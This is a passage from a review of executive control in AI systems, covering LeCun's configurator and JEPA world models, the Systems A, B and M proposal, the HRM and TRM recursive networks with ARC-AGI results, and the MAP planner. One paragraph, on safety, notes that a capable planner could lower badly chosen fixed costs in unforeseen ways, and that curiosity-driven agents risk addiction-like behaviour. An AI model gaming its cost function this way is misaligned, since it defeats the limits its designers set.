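C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

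The IC terms are intrinsic costs for conditions such as damage or a low battery. The designer sets them and training never changes them, because LeCun fears that an agent with adjustable drives could come to behave badly. The TC terms belong to the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. If a robot is far from its charger with the battery half full, the intrinsic cost is still low, but the critic can learn from stored experience that such states often lead to high intrinsic costs later.

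The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it can focus the agent on one subgoal at a time. LeCun advises against letting it change the intrinsic costs in complicated ways, because those costs may include safety limits.

The short-term memory supplies the critic with past states and the costs that followed. A similar memory could keep track of the world. If someone moves a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms have to change. One possible rule for updating an entry v with new information r is:

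vⱼ ← cⱼr + (1 − cⱼ)vⱼ

Here cⱼ measures how well entry j matches the query. This is the same gating rule as before, with cⱼ as the gate. PBWM, the gated memory model, learns from reward what is worth storing, whereas this rule only finds the entry that the new information is about. LeCun also compares the module to the hippocampus, which places it closer to Park's episodic memory than to prefrontal working memory. The configurator would presumably have to hold the current goal through distraction, but LeCun describes no mechanism for this.

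### One world model for every task

LeCun hypothesizes that people and animals have a single world-model engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and reconfigure it for each task. An animal with separate models for carrying a tray, stacking shelves and climbing a tree would have to learn three times that unsupported objects fall. With one engine, it learns this once and can reason by analogy, applying the engine as configured for one situation to another. But the engine can plan only one task at a time, which LeCun suggests is why people can do only one piece of conscious reasoning at a time.

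The hypothesis goes further than Miller and Cohen's theory, in which the PFC biases processing that other areas carry out. If the PFC contained the world model, large prefrontal injuries should destroy much of a person's understanding of how things behave. But Milner's patients often kept a normal IQ, and the patient who stirred the coffee before adding the cream could still perform both actions. A weaker version of the hypothesis could be that the PFC only runs simulations, using knowledge stored elsewhere. The limit on conscious reasoning doesn't settle whether the PFC contains the world model, because a small shared workspace like Bengio's would also produce that limit.

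### Reacting and planning

The agent has two ways to act, which LeCun compares to Kahneman's System 1 and System 2. In Mode-1, a policy module turns the current state directly into an action. In Mode-2, the agent plans:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])
F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states they lead to, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. The actor repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower the total. Once it finds a good sequence, it carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have long used it with models they wrote by hand. In LeCun's design, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost.

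For a simple example, take an agent that stands at position 0 on a line and knows that each action moves it by that amount:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

It takes two equal steps of size a, so it ends at 2a. The cost has one term for missing the goal g and one for effort:

F = (2a − g)² + 0.2a²

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

4(2a − g) + 0.4a = 0, so a = g / 2.1

If the goal is 4, the best step is about 1.90, and the agent stops at 3.81, slightly short of the goal because effort also counts. If the configurator changes the goal to −2, the best step becomes about −0.95 and the agent walks the other way. The world model is the same in both cases. The configurator could also change the weights. For example, if it raised the weight on effort from 0.2 to 4 because the battery was low, the best step towards 4 would shrink to 1.

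A real agent usually can't solve such an equation directly and has to search. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that backpropagation can calculate how a small change to each action would affect the cost. The search adjusts only the actions, with the weights held fixed. With a goal of 4, a first guess of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the actor's next guesses are 1.6, 1.86 and 1.90.

Planning is slow, so LeCun proposes that the agent turn its plans into habits by training the policy module to imitate the actions that planning produced. In the example, the module would learn to divide the goal by 2.1 without search. Miller and Cohen's traveller in England makes a similar transition after crossing enough streets. An agent can run several policies at once but carry out only one plan at a time.

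### How the configurator might work

LeCun suggests that if the modules are transformers, the configurator could control them by adding extra tokens to their input, which would change how they process the rest of it. An instruction in a prompt works in much the same way, so language models already have a version of this mechanism, but they lack a separate module that writes the instruction. For tasks that depend on spotting simple shapes quickly, the configurator might instead change the weights in the early layers of a vision network.

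The configurator's most important job would be to set subgoals. For example, a person going to work first has to reach the station and then catch a train, and reaching the station means leaving the house and starting the car. LeCun leaves open how the configurator could learn to divide a task into subgoals and calls it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months before the paper, also lists how to build and train the configurator among the things still to be defined.

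No one has yet explained how LeCun's configurator would learn to understand the task, choose the subgoals and adjust every other module. This is a serious gap, because without an explanation the configurator remains close to the little person inside the head that PBWM was meant to replace.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun considers the world model the main obstacle to progress in AI, so most of the paper is about how to train one. A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes effort on details such as ripples on a pond. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary of the next image instead:

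zₜ = enc(oₜ)
ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)
loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

The encoder turns an observation o into a representation z, a list of numbers. The predictor estimates the next representation from the current one and the action a. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor, so the encoder can learn to leave out unpredictable details. In a film of a road, for example, it could leave out the leaves on the trees but keep the cars.

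On its own, this loss has a useless solution, called collapse. If the encoder outputs zeros for every image, the predictor can predict zeros and never be wrong. LeCun proposes preventing collapse with VICReg, which makes each number in the representation vary from image to image and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. A newer method, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

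Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that this kind of training with a Gaussian constraint recovers the true variables of the world, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution. The proof covers worlds whose variables are independent and change by random steps. Within that class, no other distribution guarantees recovery.

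They also proved that an agent can plan as well with the learned representation as with the true variables if rotating the variables leaves the cost unchanged. Distance to a goal meets this condition when the goal goes through the same encoder, because rotation preserves distances. If the cost depends only on the height of a cup, the agent would first have to find which direction in its representation corresponds to height. Making some variables count more than others is a large part of the configurator's job, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that matters most for executive control.

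### Robots and simulated tasks

Researchers have since built several JEPA world models that can plan. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of internet video, then became a world model that takes actions into account after training on fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested this model on robot arms in two laboratories, using images to specify the goals and no training for the specific tasks.

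The robot reached the target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved an object it was already holding to the right place in 75%. It picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. The scores for each laboratory are multiples of 10%, so each probably ran only about ten trials per task. With so few trials, chance could explain why the robot did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one.

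For picking and placing, the researchers supplied three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. After achieving one goal, the system moved on to the next. It planned the movements itself, but people did the configurator's most important job, dividing the task into subgoals. V-JEPA 2 therefore has a world model and a cost but no configurator.

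In *LeWorldModel* (2026), Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, built a much smaller system. It has 15 million parameters and can be trained on a single graphics processor in a few hours. To plan, it predicts the results of 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 whose results are closest to the goal image, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this up to 30 times.

The researchers compared LeWorldModel on simulated tasks with PLDM, which also learns its encoder from scratch, and DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained vision model. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM on this task and planned up to 48 times faster. DINO-WM did slightly better when a robot arm had to move a cube, and both PLDM and DINO-WM did better in Two-Room, where the agent only has to go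 through a door into another room.

The Two-Room result is surprising because the agent's position could be read almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's representation. A linear readout's estimates correlated at 0.996 with the true position, the same as for PLDM. Maes and colleagues suggest that the fault lies in the model's predictions or in the planning procedure.

LeWorldModel has no configurator either. The goal image changes the cost while the world model stays fixed, as in the example with the two steps. The tests also provide little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar problems. In three of the four tasks, the goal was a situation that occurred 25 time steps later in a recorded run, so it was always nearby and reachable.

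### Planning on several timescales

Maes and colleagues name short horizons as a limitation of their system and suggest a remedy that LeCun proposed in 2022, a hierarchy of world models. In a hierarchical JEPA, the upper level makes rough predictions far ahead and the lower level makes detailed ones for the near future. A driver, for example, can't predict every turn of the wheel on the way to work, but can predict roughly when the car will arrive. The upper level's "actions" are targets for the level below.

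*H-JEPA* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, trains such a hierarchy end to end, and *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes how the hierarchy plans. In a four-level version, one step covers 5, 10, 20 or 40 time steps of the environment, depending on the level, so a plan for 40 time steps takes eight steps at the bottom level and one at the top. Planning begins at the top, and each lower level looks for actions whose predicted result matches the target from the level above. According to *H-JEPA*, this beats single-level planning and uses a fraction of the computation.

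Hierarchy also helped on a real robot. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports that a related system, HWM, raised the success rate for picking up and placing an object from 0% to 70%. The 0% probably comes from planning without intermediate goal images, since V-JEPA 2 had managed the same kind of task with them.

These systems find some of their own subgoals, which is part of what LeCun wanted from the configurator. They do this by applying the same search at every level, with no separate controller. But someone still has to supply the final goal, and the hierarchy can't drop that goal, return to it later or change what the encoder extracts. *FF-JEPA* (2026) makes the learned subgoals depend on the task, which brings them closer to LeCun's description.

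### Configurable perception

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to building a configurator in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. In their system, ConfigWM, a written description of the task determines what the encoder extracts from an image. The encoder therefore represents the same picture of several coloured blocks differently when the description names a different block.

To train the encoder, the researchers took recordings of Two-Room, Push-T and the cube task and added up to eight moving objects that resembled the real target. The encoder received the cluttered image and the description, and learned to predict the original image's representation. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a world model of the same type as LeWorldModel's on its output.

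With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of the success rate it had with none, while the other world models kept 42.0% of theirs. On average across the three environments, it beat the best competing method by 22.3%. Training the other models on cluttered images didn't reliably help them.

Shen and colleagues then changed the description to name the wrong object, but kept the images, task, world model and planning method the same. Success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% that random actions achieved. This is good evidence that the description controls what the system does. The test resembles a Stroop experiment in which only the instruction changes.

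The comparison with the other models is less convincing, because they couldn't use the description. When several similar blocks are moving, a model that doesn't know which one matters lacks information as well as an executive mechanism. A fairer baseline would give an ordinary world model the same description as an extra input. The encoder had also trained on the same kinds of distractors as in the test, with the clean image as the correct answer, so the results don't show that it can ignore new kinds.

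ConfigWM also implements only a small part of the configurator. It adjusts perception but not the cost or the planning method, and a person writes the description. Nothing in the system chooses the task, keeps it in memory or replaces it when circumstances change.

*Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) automated a smaller decision, the choice of how much of a world model's representation to use for planning. Its version of LeWorldModel puts the most useful information at the start of the representation, and an extra network takes the starting image and the goal image and sets how much of the representation the planner uses. Success rates were up to about seven percentage points higher than with tuned versions of LeWorldModel, and the planner used 56% less of the representation on average. The extra network learned its settings without a written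 description, but it controls only the amount of information, and that amount stays fixed during each attempt.

### Systems A, B and M

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik turn from how an agent acts to how it learns. They argue that current models learn essentially nothing once they are in use. People choose the data, decide when each kind of training begins and check the results. Children do all this themselves, and a toddler given a new toy may try it out, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions or stop and think.

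The proposed architecture has three parts. The first, System A, learns by observation, as babies do when they learn to distinguish the sounds of their own language. A JEPA trained on video is an example. System A handles large amounts of data well, but it can't choose what to look at and has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences. The second, System B, learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning or a child's first steps. It can find new solutions but needs many attempts. System A's predictions let System B plan instead of guessing, and System B's actions provide more informative data for System A.

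Learning from observation and learning from action are different from Kahneman's two systems, which are ways of thinking. A person can learn in either way with or without slow reasoning.

System M, the controller, monitors a few simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or low energy, and opens and closes connections between System A, System B and a memory for past events. For example, during sleep it would shut off the senses and the muscles while the other two systems learn from replayed memories. While the agent is awake, System M would select whether to follow a habit or plan, and whether to explore or watch someone else. This resembles the gating in PBWM, but here the gates connect whole systems.

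Unlike the configurator, which prepares an agent for a task, System M mainly controls when the agent learns and what it learns from. Their roles overlap because System M can also set targets for the other systems and choose between habit and planning.

Dupoux and colleagues propose to hard-wire System M, so that an agent doesn't learn its rules for switching during its lifetime. Something else then has to find those rules, and they suggest an artificial form of evolution with two levels of optimisation. A set of parameters φ plays the part of the genes:

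A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)
Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

At the inner level, Systems A and B learn from the environment throughout the agent's life, while M stays the same. At the outer level, a fitness function scores the whole life, and the optimiser changes φ so that later agents do better. Researchers would design only the fitness function and the environments.

This is a possible answer to the question LeCun left open in 2022 of where the controller comes from, but it requires a lot of simulated data because a whole life counts as one data point at the outer level. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of simulated lives with millions of data points each, or at least a trillion data points in total. They suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable.

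A fixed controller is also an odd model of the prefrontal cortex. Dupoux and colleagues compare System M to the routing functions in Miller and Cohen's theory, but in that theory the prefrontal cortex learns new goals and rules from experience. They admit that hard-wiring may seem "a bit extreme", since people can pick up new ways of learning at school. They reply that a fixed rule can have flexible results. For example, if System M always directs attention to someone who is pointing or making eye contact, a child can learn almost anything from a teacher.

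The paper has no experiments and describes the architecture as a blueprint. It points out that parts of System M already exist separately. Some reinforcement learning systems replay their most surprising memories, and in 2017 Hamrick and colleagues built a controller that decides how much to simulate before acting. Researchers have also taught language models to switch between quick answers and longer searches. Nobody has combined these parts in one controller, so it is unknown whether a combined system would learn faster or generalise better than one that follows a fixed training schedule.

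### Objections to planning with a world model

A better world model may not be enough for long plans. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* cites analyses in which planning far ahead failed even when the predictions were perfect. One of them attributes the failure to the planning objective. Most of the systems above try to end up as close as possible to the goal, which can be wrong in the short term. If the goal is behind a wall and the door is at the far end, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead will press up against the wall. This weakens LeCun's claim that the world model is the main obstacle, but it strengthens the case for something that does the configurator's job, because good subgoals would solve the problem.

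The same paper proposes an upper level that learns what the planner below it can achieve by training on the planner's actual results. H-JEPA's upper levels, by contrast, learn only to predict the world.

Planning can also make a model's mistakes worse, because the search favors actions with good predicted outcomes, even when those predictions are wrong. Achituve and colleagues cite research showing that a model can predict its training data accurately and still be wrong about the states a planner reaches. A configurator that kept giving the agent new tasks would send it into unfamiliar states more often.

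Some agents may gain little from predicting outcomes. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) is about agents that operate software by clicking and typing. In the standard method, the agent suggests several actions, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and a judge picks the best. The benefit was small when the agent had a tutorial for the task. A tutorial already divides the task into subgoals, and the agent may have needed those more than the predictions.

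For safety, LeCun relies on fixed intrinsic costs to keep an agent's behaviour within limits. But a designer can choose these costs badly, and a capable planner will find ways to lower them that the designer didn't foresee. Dupoux and colleagues raise a similar concern about agents that act on internal signals such as curiosity. They compare the danger to addiction in animals and suggest that people may need to inspect and restrict System M.

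### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun, a professor at New York University, has left Meta and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop world models. His recent papers continue the 2022 programme, but they are mainly about training world models and planning with them, and much less about the configurator.

In 2022, LeCun gave two reasons why larger language models would not be enough. One was that predicting tokens suits text but not continuous signals such as video. LeWorldModel's planning speed gives some support to compact representations, though it was compared with another JEPA, not a language model. The other was that language models could reason only in very limited ways, and that giving them a goal on the spot was "essentially impossible". That has turned out to be wrong. Language models now take their goals from prompts, and with written reasoning the best of them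 sort cards as well as people do, without a configurator or a separate world model.

The March 2026 paper makes a different criticism, that models stop learning after training. Their weights do stop changing, but a model can still pick up a new rule from examples in its prompt, as Russin, Pavlick and Frank showed with the coloured animals. The model loses what it learns this way when the context ends, unless another system saves it. Dupoux and colleagues mention prompting only as a way for users to adapt a model. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik think machines able to learn independently across many areas are "probably decades away".

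## Networks with a slow planning module and a fast working module

LeCun's hierarchical planners have an upper level that looks far ahead and a lower level that works out the details. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025), by researchers at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence and their colleagues, describes a puzzle-solving network with a similar division. The network, HRM, has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast module for detailed computation, because higher areas of the brain also work more slowly than the lower areas they guide. HRM has 27 million parameters, yet it beat some far larger language models on a well-known reasoning test, and other researchers then analysed it to find out why.

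### Two nested loops

Each module is a small transformer with its own state. The fast module computes its next state from its current state z_L, the slow module's state z_H, and the puzzle x.

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

After T of these updates, the slow module makes one:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The slow module receives the puzzle only indirectly, through the fast module's output. After N cycles, each with T fast updates and one slow update, the network reads its answer from the slow module's state, z_H, alone. In the experiments N and T were both 2, so one pass had six updates, in the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. The network then carries both modules' states into another pass, for up to 16 passes in total. Since each module has four layers, a full run is as deep as a 384-layer network (4 × 6 × 16).

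Ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle early, so later steps change almost nothing. The nesting in HRM is meant to solve this problem. The slow module's state stays fixed while the fast module settles, then changes and gives the fast module a new problem to work on. This is a little like the prefrontal cortex holding a goal steady while other brain areas work, but the design doesn't give the slow module a goal, so training determines what it holds.

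### The training shortcut and the halting rule

Backpropagating through all these steps would take a lot of memory. HRM therefore calculates the gradient only for the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as constant. The justification is that if the updates settle at a fixed point z*, the effect of the weights θ on it is

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

Here F is the update, J measures how strongly the new state depends on the old one, and I is the identity matrix. HRM replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I. For example, the update z ← 0.5z + θ settles at 2θ, so the true gradient is 2, while the shortcut gives 1, which has the right sign but is half the size.

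The formula applies only if the states have settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objects that HRM applies the shortcut after only four updates, while its states are still changing.

In deep supervision, training compares the network's answer with the solution after each pass and adjusts the weights. The next pass starts from the states the previous one ended with, but no error signal travels back into the previous pass. The network thus learns to improve whatever answer it has so far.

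A halting rule decides when to stop. The network estimates the value of halting and of continuing, and training moves the estimates towards these targets:

G_halt = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0
G_continue = the larger of the two estimates after the next pass

If the network scores halting at 0.3 and continuing at 0.7, it continues. Wang and colleagues compare this to the way people switch between quick and deliberate thinking. But according to Jolicoeur-Martineau, HRM used the rule only in training and always ran 16 passes in the final tests. The rule mainly saved training time by keeping the average below two passes per Sudoku.

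### HRM's scores

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on hard Sudokus, on finding the shortest path through 30 × 30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI, a benchmark devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. An ARC-AGI task consists of two or three pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after the same transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder tasks than the 2019 original.

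The researchers trained HRM from random weights on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. For Sudoku and ARC-AGI, they created more examples from these by making changes that preserve the rules, such as swapping colours or rotating grids. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved by HRM, by a transformer of the same size that answers directly, and by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time.

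| Test | Direct transformer | o3-mini-high | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Mazes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 34.5 | 40.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The abstract describes HRM as nearly perfect on Sudoku with 1,000 training examples, but HRM came close to perfect accuracy only when it trained on the full set of 3.8 million. The comparison with o3-mini-high is also uneven, because HRM had trained specifically on these puzzles.

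To support the analogy with the brain, Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λ's are the variances along each direction. Three equal variances give a PR of 3, but the PR is close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the others. Before training, the two modules had about the same PR. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a PR of 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of about 3. The ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25.

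Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the network computes its answer from the slow module's state. That state must therefore differ for every puzzle, which alone could make the slow module's activity more varied.

### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks and then changed one part of the system at a time. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The first score is lower than the published one but still impressive for such a small network.

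The team then replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. With a single pass, the two performed equally well. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap.

Repeated refinement mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single test pass than a network trained with only one. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each task, was also important, but 30 copies per task brought the score within 4% of the maximum, whereas HRM had used 1,000.

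These results suggest why HRM did so much better than the direct transformer in the original paper. That comparison changed the architecture and added refinement at the same time, so the slow and fast modules got credit for a gain that came mostly from refinement. Refinement needs no division between planner and worker, even if feedback loops in the brain inspired it too, as Wang and colleagues could argue. The Universal Transformer, an earlier design, already combined a loop with a halting rule.

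ARC Prize also found that HRM doesn't infer a rule from the examples when it answers. It receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the task. It has to learn beforehand, from the task's example pairs, which transformation goes with which code, so it can't attempt a task that was absent from its training. When the team trained HRM only on examples from the 400 tasks in the test, without the other 560, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full version. (The test answers themselves were never in the training data.)

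Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch that directs activity along existing tracks. HRM instead has to learn each new rule through training, so its ARC-AGI score is poor evidence of flexible control, regardless of what its slow module does.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, keeps the refinement and drops most of the rest. It has one network with two layers and 5 to 7 million parameters. It still has two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without reference to the brain, as the current answer (y) and the working that leads to it (z). The same network updates z six times and then y once. The input includes the puzzle only when the network updates z, so the network can use the puzzle's presence to distinguish the two tasks.

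TRM solved 87.4% of the Sudokus, 85.3% of the mazes, 44.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, more than HRM on all four. The Sudoku score comes from a version without self-attention, and that version solved none of the mazes. With self-attention, TRM solved 74.7% of the Sudokus. The TRM paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

The ablations on Sudoku show which choices mattered:

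| Version | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for y and z | 82.4 |
| Four layers, fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Seven states | 77.6 |
| One state | 71.9 |
| HRM's gradient shortcut | 56.5 |
| HRM | 55.0 |

Going back to two networks doubled the number of parameters and lowered the score. TRM normally backpropagates through the whole last round of seven updates, and replacing this with HRM's gradient shortcut caused the biggest loss, lowering TRM's score almost to HRM's level. Wang and colleagues had defended the shortcut partly because it was more plausible for a brain, so this brain-inspired choice seems to have hurt performance.

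TRM kept part of the hierarchy, though. The state z still changes six times as often as y, and the version with one state did much worse. The ablations are evidence against a separate planning module, but they don't show whether having a slow state and a fast one helps.

TRM's architecture again explains only part of its score on ARC-AGI. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, attribute a substantial share of the score to solving many altered copies of each task and taking a majority vote on the answers. A small transformer without a slow module can also match TRM's score. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. That transformer also reached 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

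### Whether a slow state helps

Two studies from 2026 examined the slow state more closely. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with other networks on Sudoku. Transformers that repeatedly updated a single state did about as well as HRM, and one solved slightly more puzzles. A transformer that made only one pass did far worse.

They also altered HRM's states while it ran. On Sudoku, the share of correct cells fell by 26 percentage points when they erased the slow state at the last pass, and by 9 when they froze it early on. Freezing the fast state had almost no effect. The slow state therefore seems to hold a draft of the solution, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had suggested.

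On mazes, by contrast, the fast state carried the unfinished route. From the fifth pass onwards, swapping in the fast state from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the last pass. That the modules' roles depend this much on the puzzle is evidence against describing the slow module as a planner and the fast one as its worker.

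Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, asked why TRM had done worse with one state. In their own runs, a plain single-state network solved over 99% of its training Sudokus but only 55% of new ones, so it was memorising. They kept the single state s but made its entries change at different speeds:

s ← (1 − a) ⊙ s + a ⊙ f(s, x)

This has the same form as the gating rule, except that each entry's rate a is fixed and doesn't depend on the input. The fastest entries have a rate of 1 and keep only the latest result. The slowest have a rate of 1/49 and retain about 54% of their old content after 30 updates. The network reads its answer only from the slower half.

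This network, STRM, solved 91.2% of new Sudokus at the end of training. It solved 81.9% when every entry had the same rate, and 86.9% when it could read its answer from all the entries. A mixture of speeds therefore helps on Sudoku. Glass and colleagues think it helps by making memorisation harder. They get the benefit from a fixed averaging rule, without a second module or a second learned state.

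The advantage did not extend to mazes, where the best STRM and TRM results were about equal. On ARC-AGI, STRM scored 50.0% and 8.3%, but Glass and colleagues compared these scores with TRM's published results rather than retraining TRM.

Their results are also a reason to be cautious about small differences between these models. When they trained TRM twice on Sudoku with the same settings, both runs peaked at about 88%, but the final networks scored 70.0% and 84.6%. On mazes, they found that TRM's original training data contained altered mazes with inconsistent solutions. With correct solutions and a revised training recipe, TRM reached 94.5%. This gain of about nine points over its published score is nearly as large as TRM's original 11-point lead over HRM on mazes.

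### ARC-AGI scores in late 2026

HRM's 40.3% is now far below the best results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. Systems in the 2026 ARC Prize competition must run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won its ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. Small networks have also improved, and one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

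ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is closer to a test of executive function. It puts an agent in an interactive environment without stating the rules or the goal, so the agent has to explore, remember what it has learned and plan. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

Scores on this test depend heavily on what the system keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, from a provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning state. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard setup, 81.2%. Better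 memory can thus add 30 points or more to a model's score without changing its weights.

Such results are hard to credit to a single part of a system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top competition entries, which scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and a refiner then checks and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices that work together.

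## Planning modules built around a language model

A planner can also be a program outside the network that calls an unchanged language model many times and gives it a different job each time. Webb, Mondal and colleagues built a system with six such jobs, each with a counterpart in the PFC, and described it in *A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models* (2023). The team, which included Momennejad, later renamed the system the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) and published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

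Nearly all the tests used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. The scores show how much the modules changed the behaviour of one fixed model, but not what language models can do today, because that model is now outdated.

### Functions that work alone but not together

Momennejad and others had earlier asked language models to find routes through buildings described in text ("room 4 is connected to room 7"). The routes often used doors that didn't exist or went in circles. But when the researchers asked about one of these doors separately, the models could identify it as nonexistent. Webb and colleagues concluded that language models can sometimes perform the separate functions of planning but don't coordinate them to reach a goal. Miller and Cohen's coffee-making patient had a similar problem.

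A narrower possible explanation is that the models did not check their work unless asked. A question about one door directs the model to the relevant fact, while a request for a route leaves it to check every step unprompted.

### One planning cycle

| Module | Job | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Sets a subgoal on the way to the final goal | Anterior PFC |
| Actor | Proposes possible actions | Dorsolateral PFC |
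| Monitor | Checks the actions against the rules and explains any errors | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Predicts the state that each action leads to | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain from that state | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the subgoal or final goal has been reached | Anterior PFC |

All six modules are the same language model with different prompts, most of which include two or three worked examples. A cycle begins with the current state and a subgoal. The actor proposes two actions, and the monitor sends back any that break the rules, with an explanation. The predictor predicts the state that each valid action leads to, and the actor proposes further actions from there. After two steps of this search, the evaluator scores the resulting states. The system adds the first action on the best branch to its plan,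 and the orchestrator checks whether the subgoal has been reached. If not, the cycle starts again from the predicted state. The system does all of this before it acts, so it gets no outside feedback while planning.

Ordinary program code calls the modules in a fixed order and stores the current subgoal and the growing plan. The researchers therefore wrote most of the missing coordination themselves, and the orchestrator only outputs yes or no. This weakens the analogy with Miller and Cohen's theory, because the code stores the goal and the "dorsolateral" actor generates the actions instead of biasing other parts of the system.

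### A Tower of Hanoi problem step by step

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. People depend heavily on the PFC to solve it.

GPT-4's training data surely included descriptions of the puzzle, so the researchers disguised it. Lists A, B and C replace the pegs, and numbers replace the disks, with 0 as the largest disk. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller. The table shows the shortest solution for moving all three numbers from A to C.

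| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 2 | | |
| 2 from A to C | 0, 1 | | 2 |
| 1 from A to B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 from C to B | 0 | 1, 2 | |
| 0 from A to C | | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 2 from B to A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 from B to C | 2 | | 0, 1 |
| 2 from A to C | | | 0, 1, 2 |
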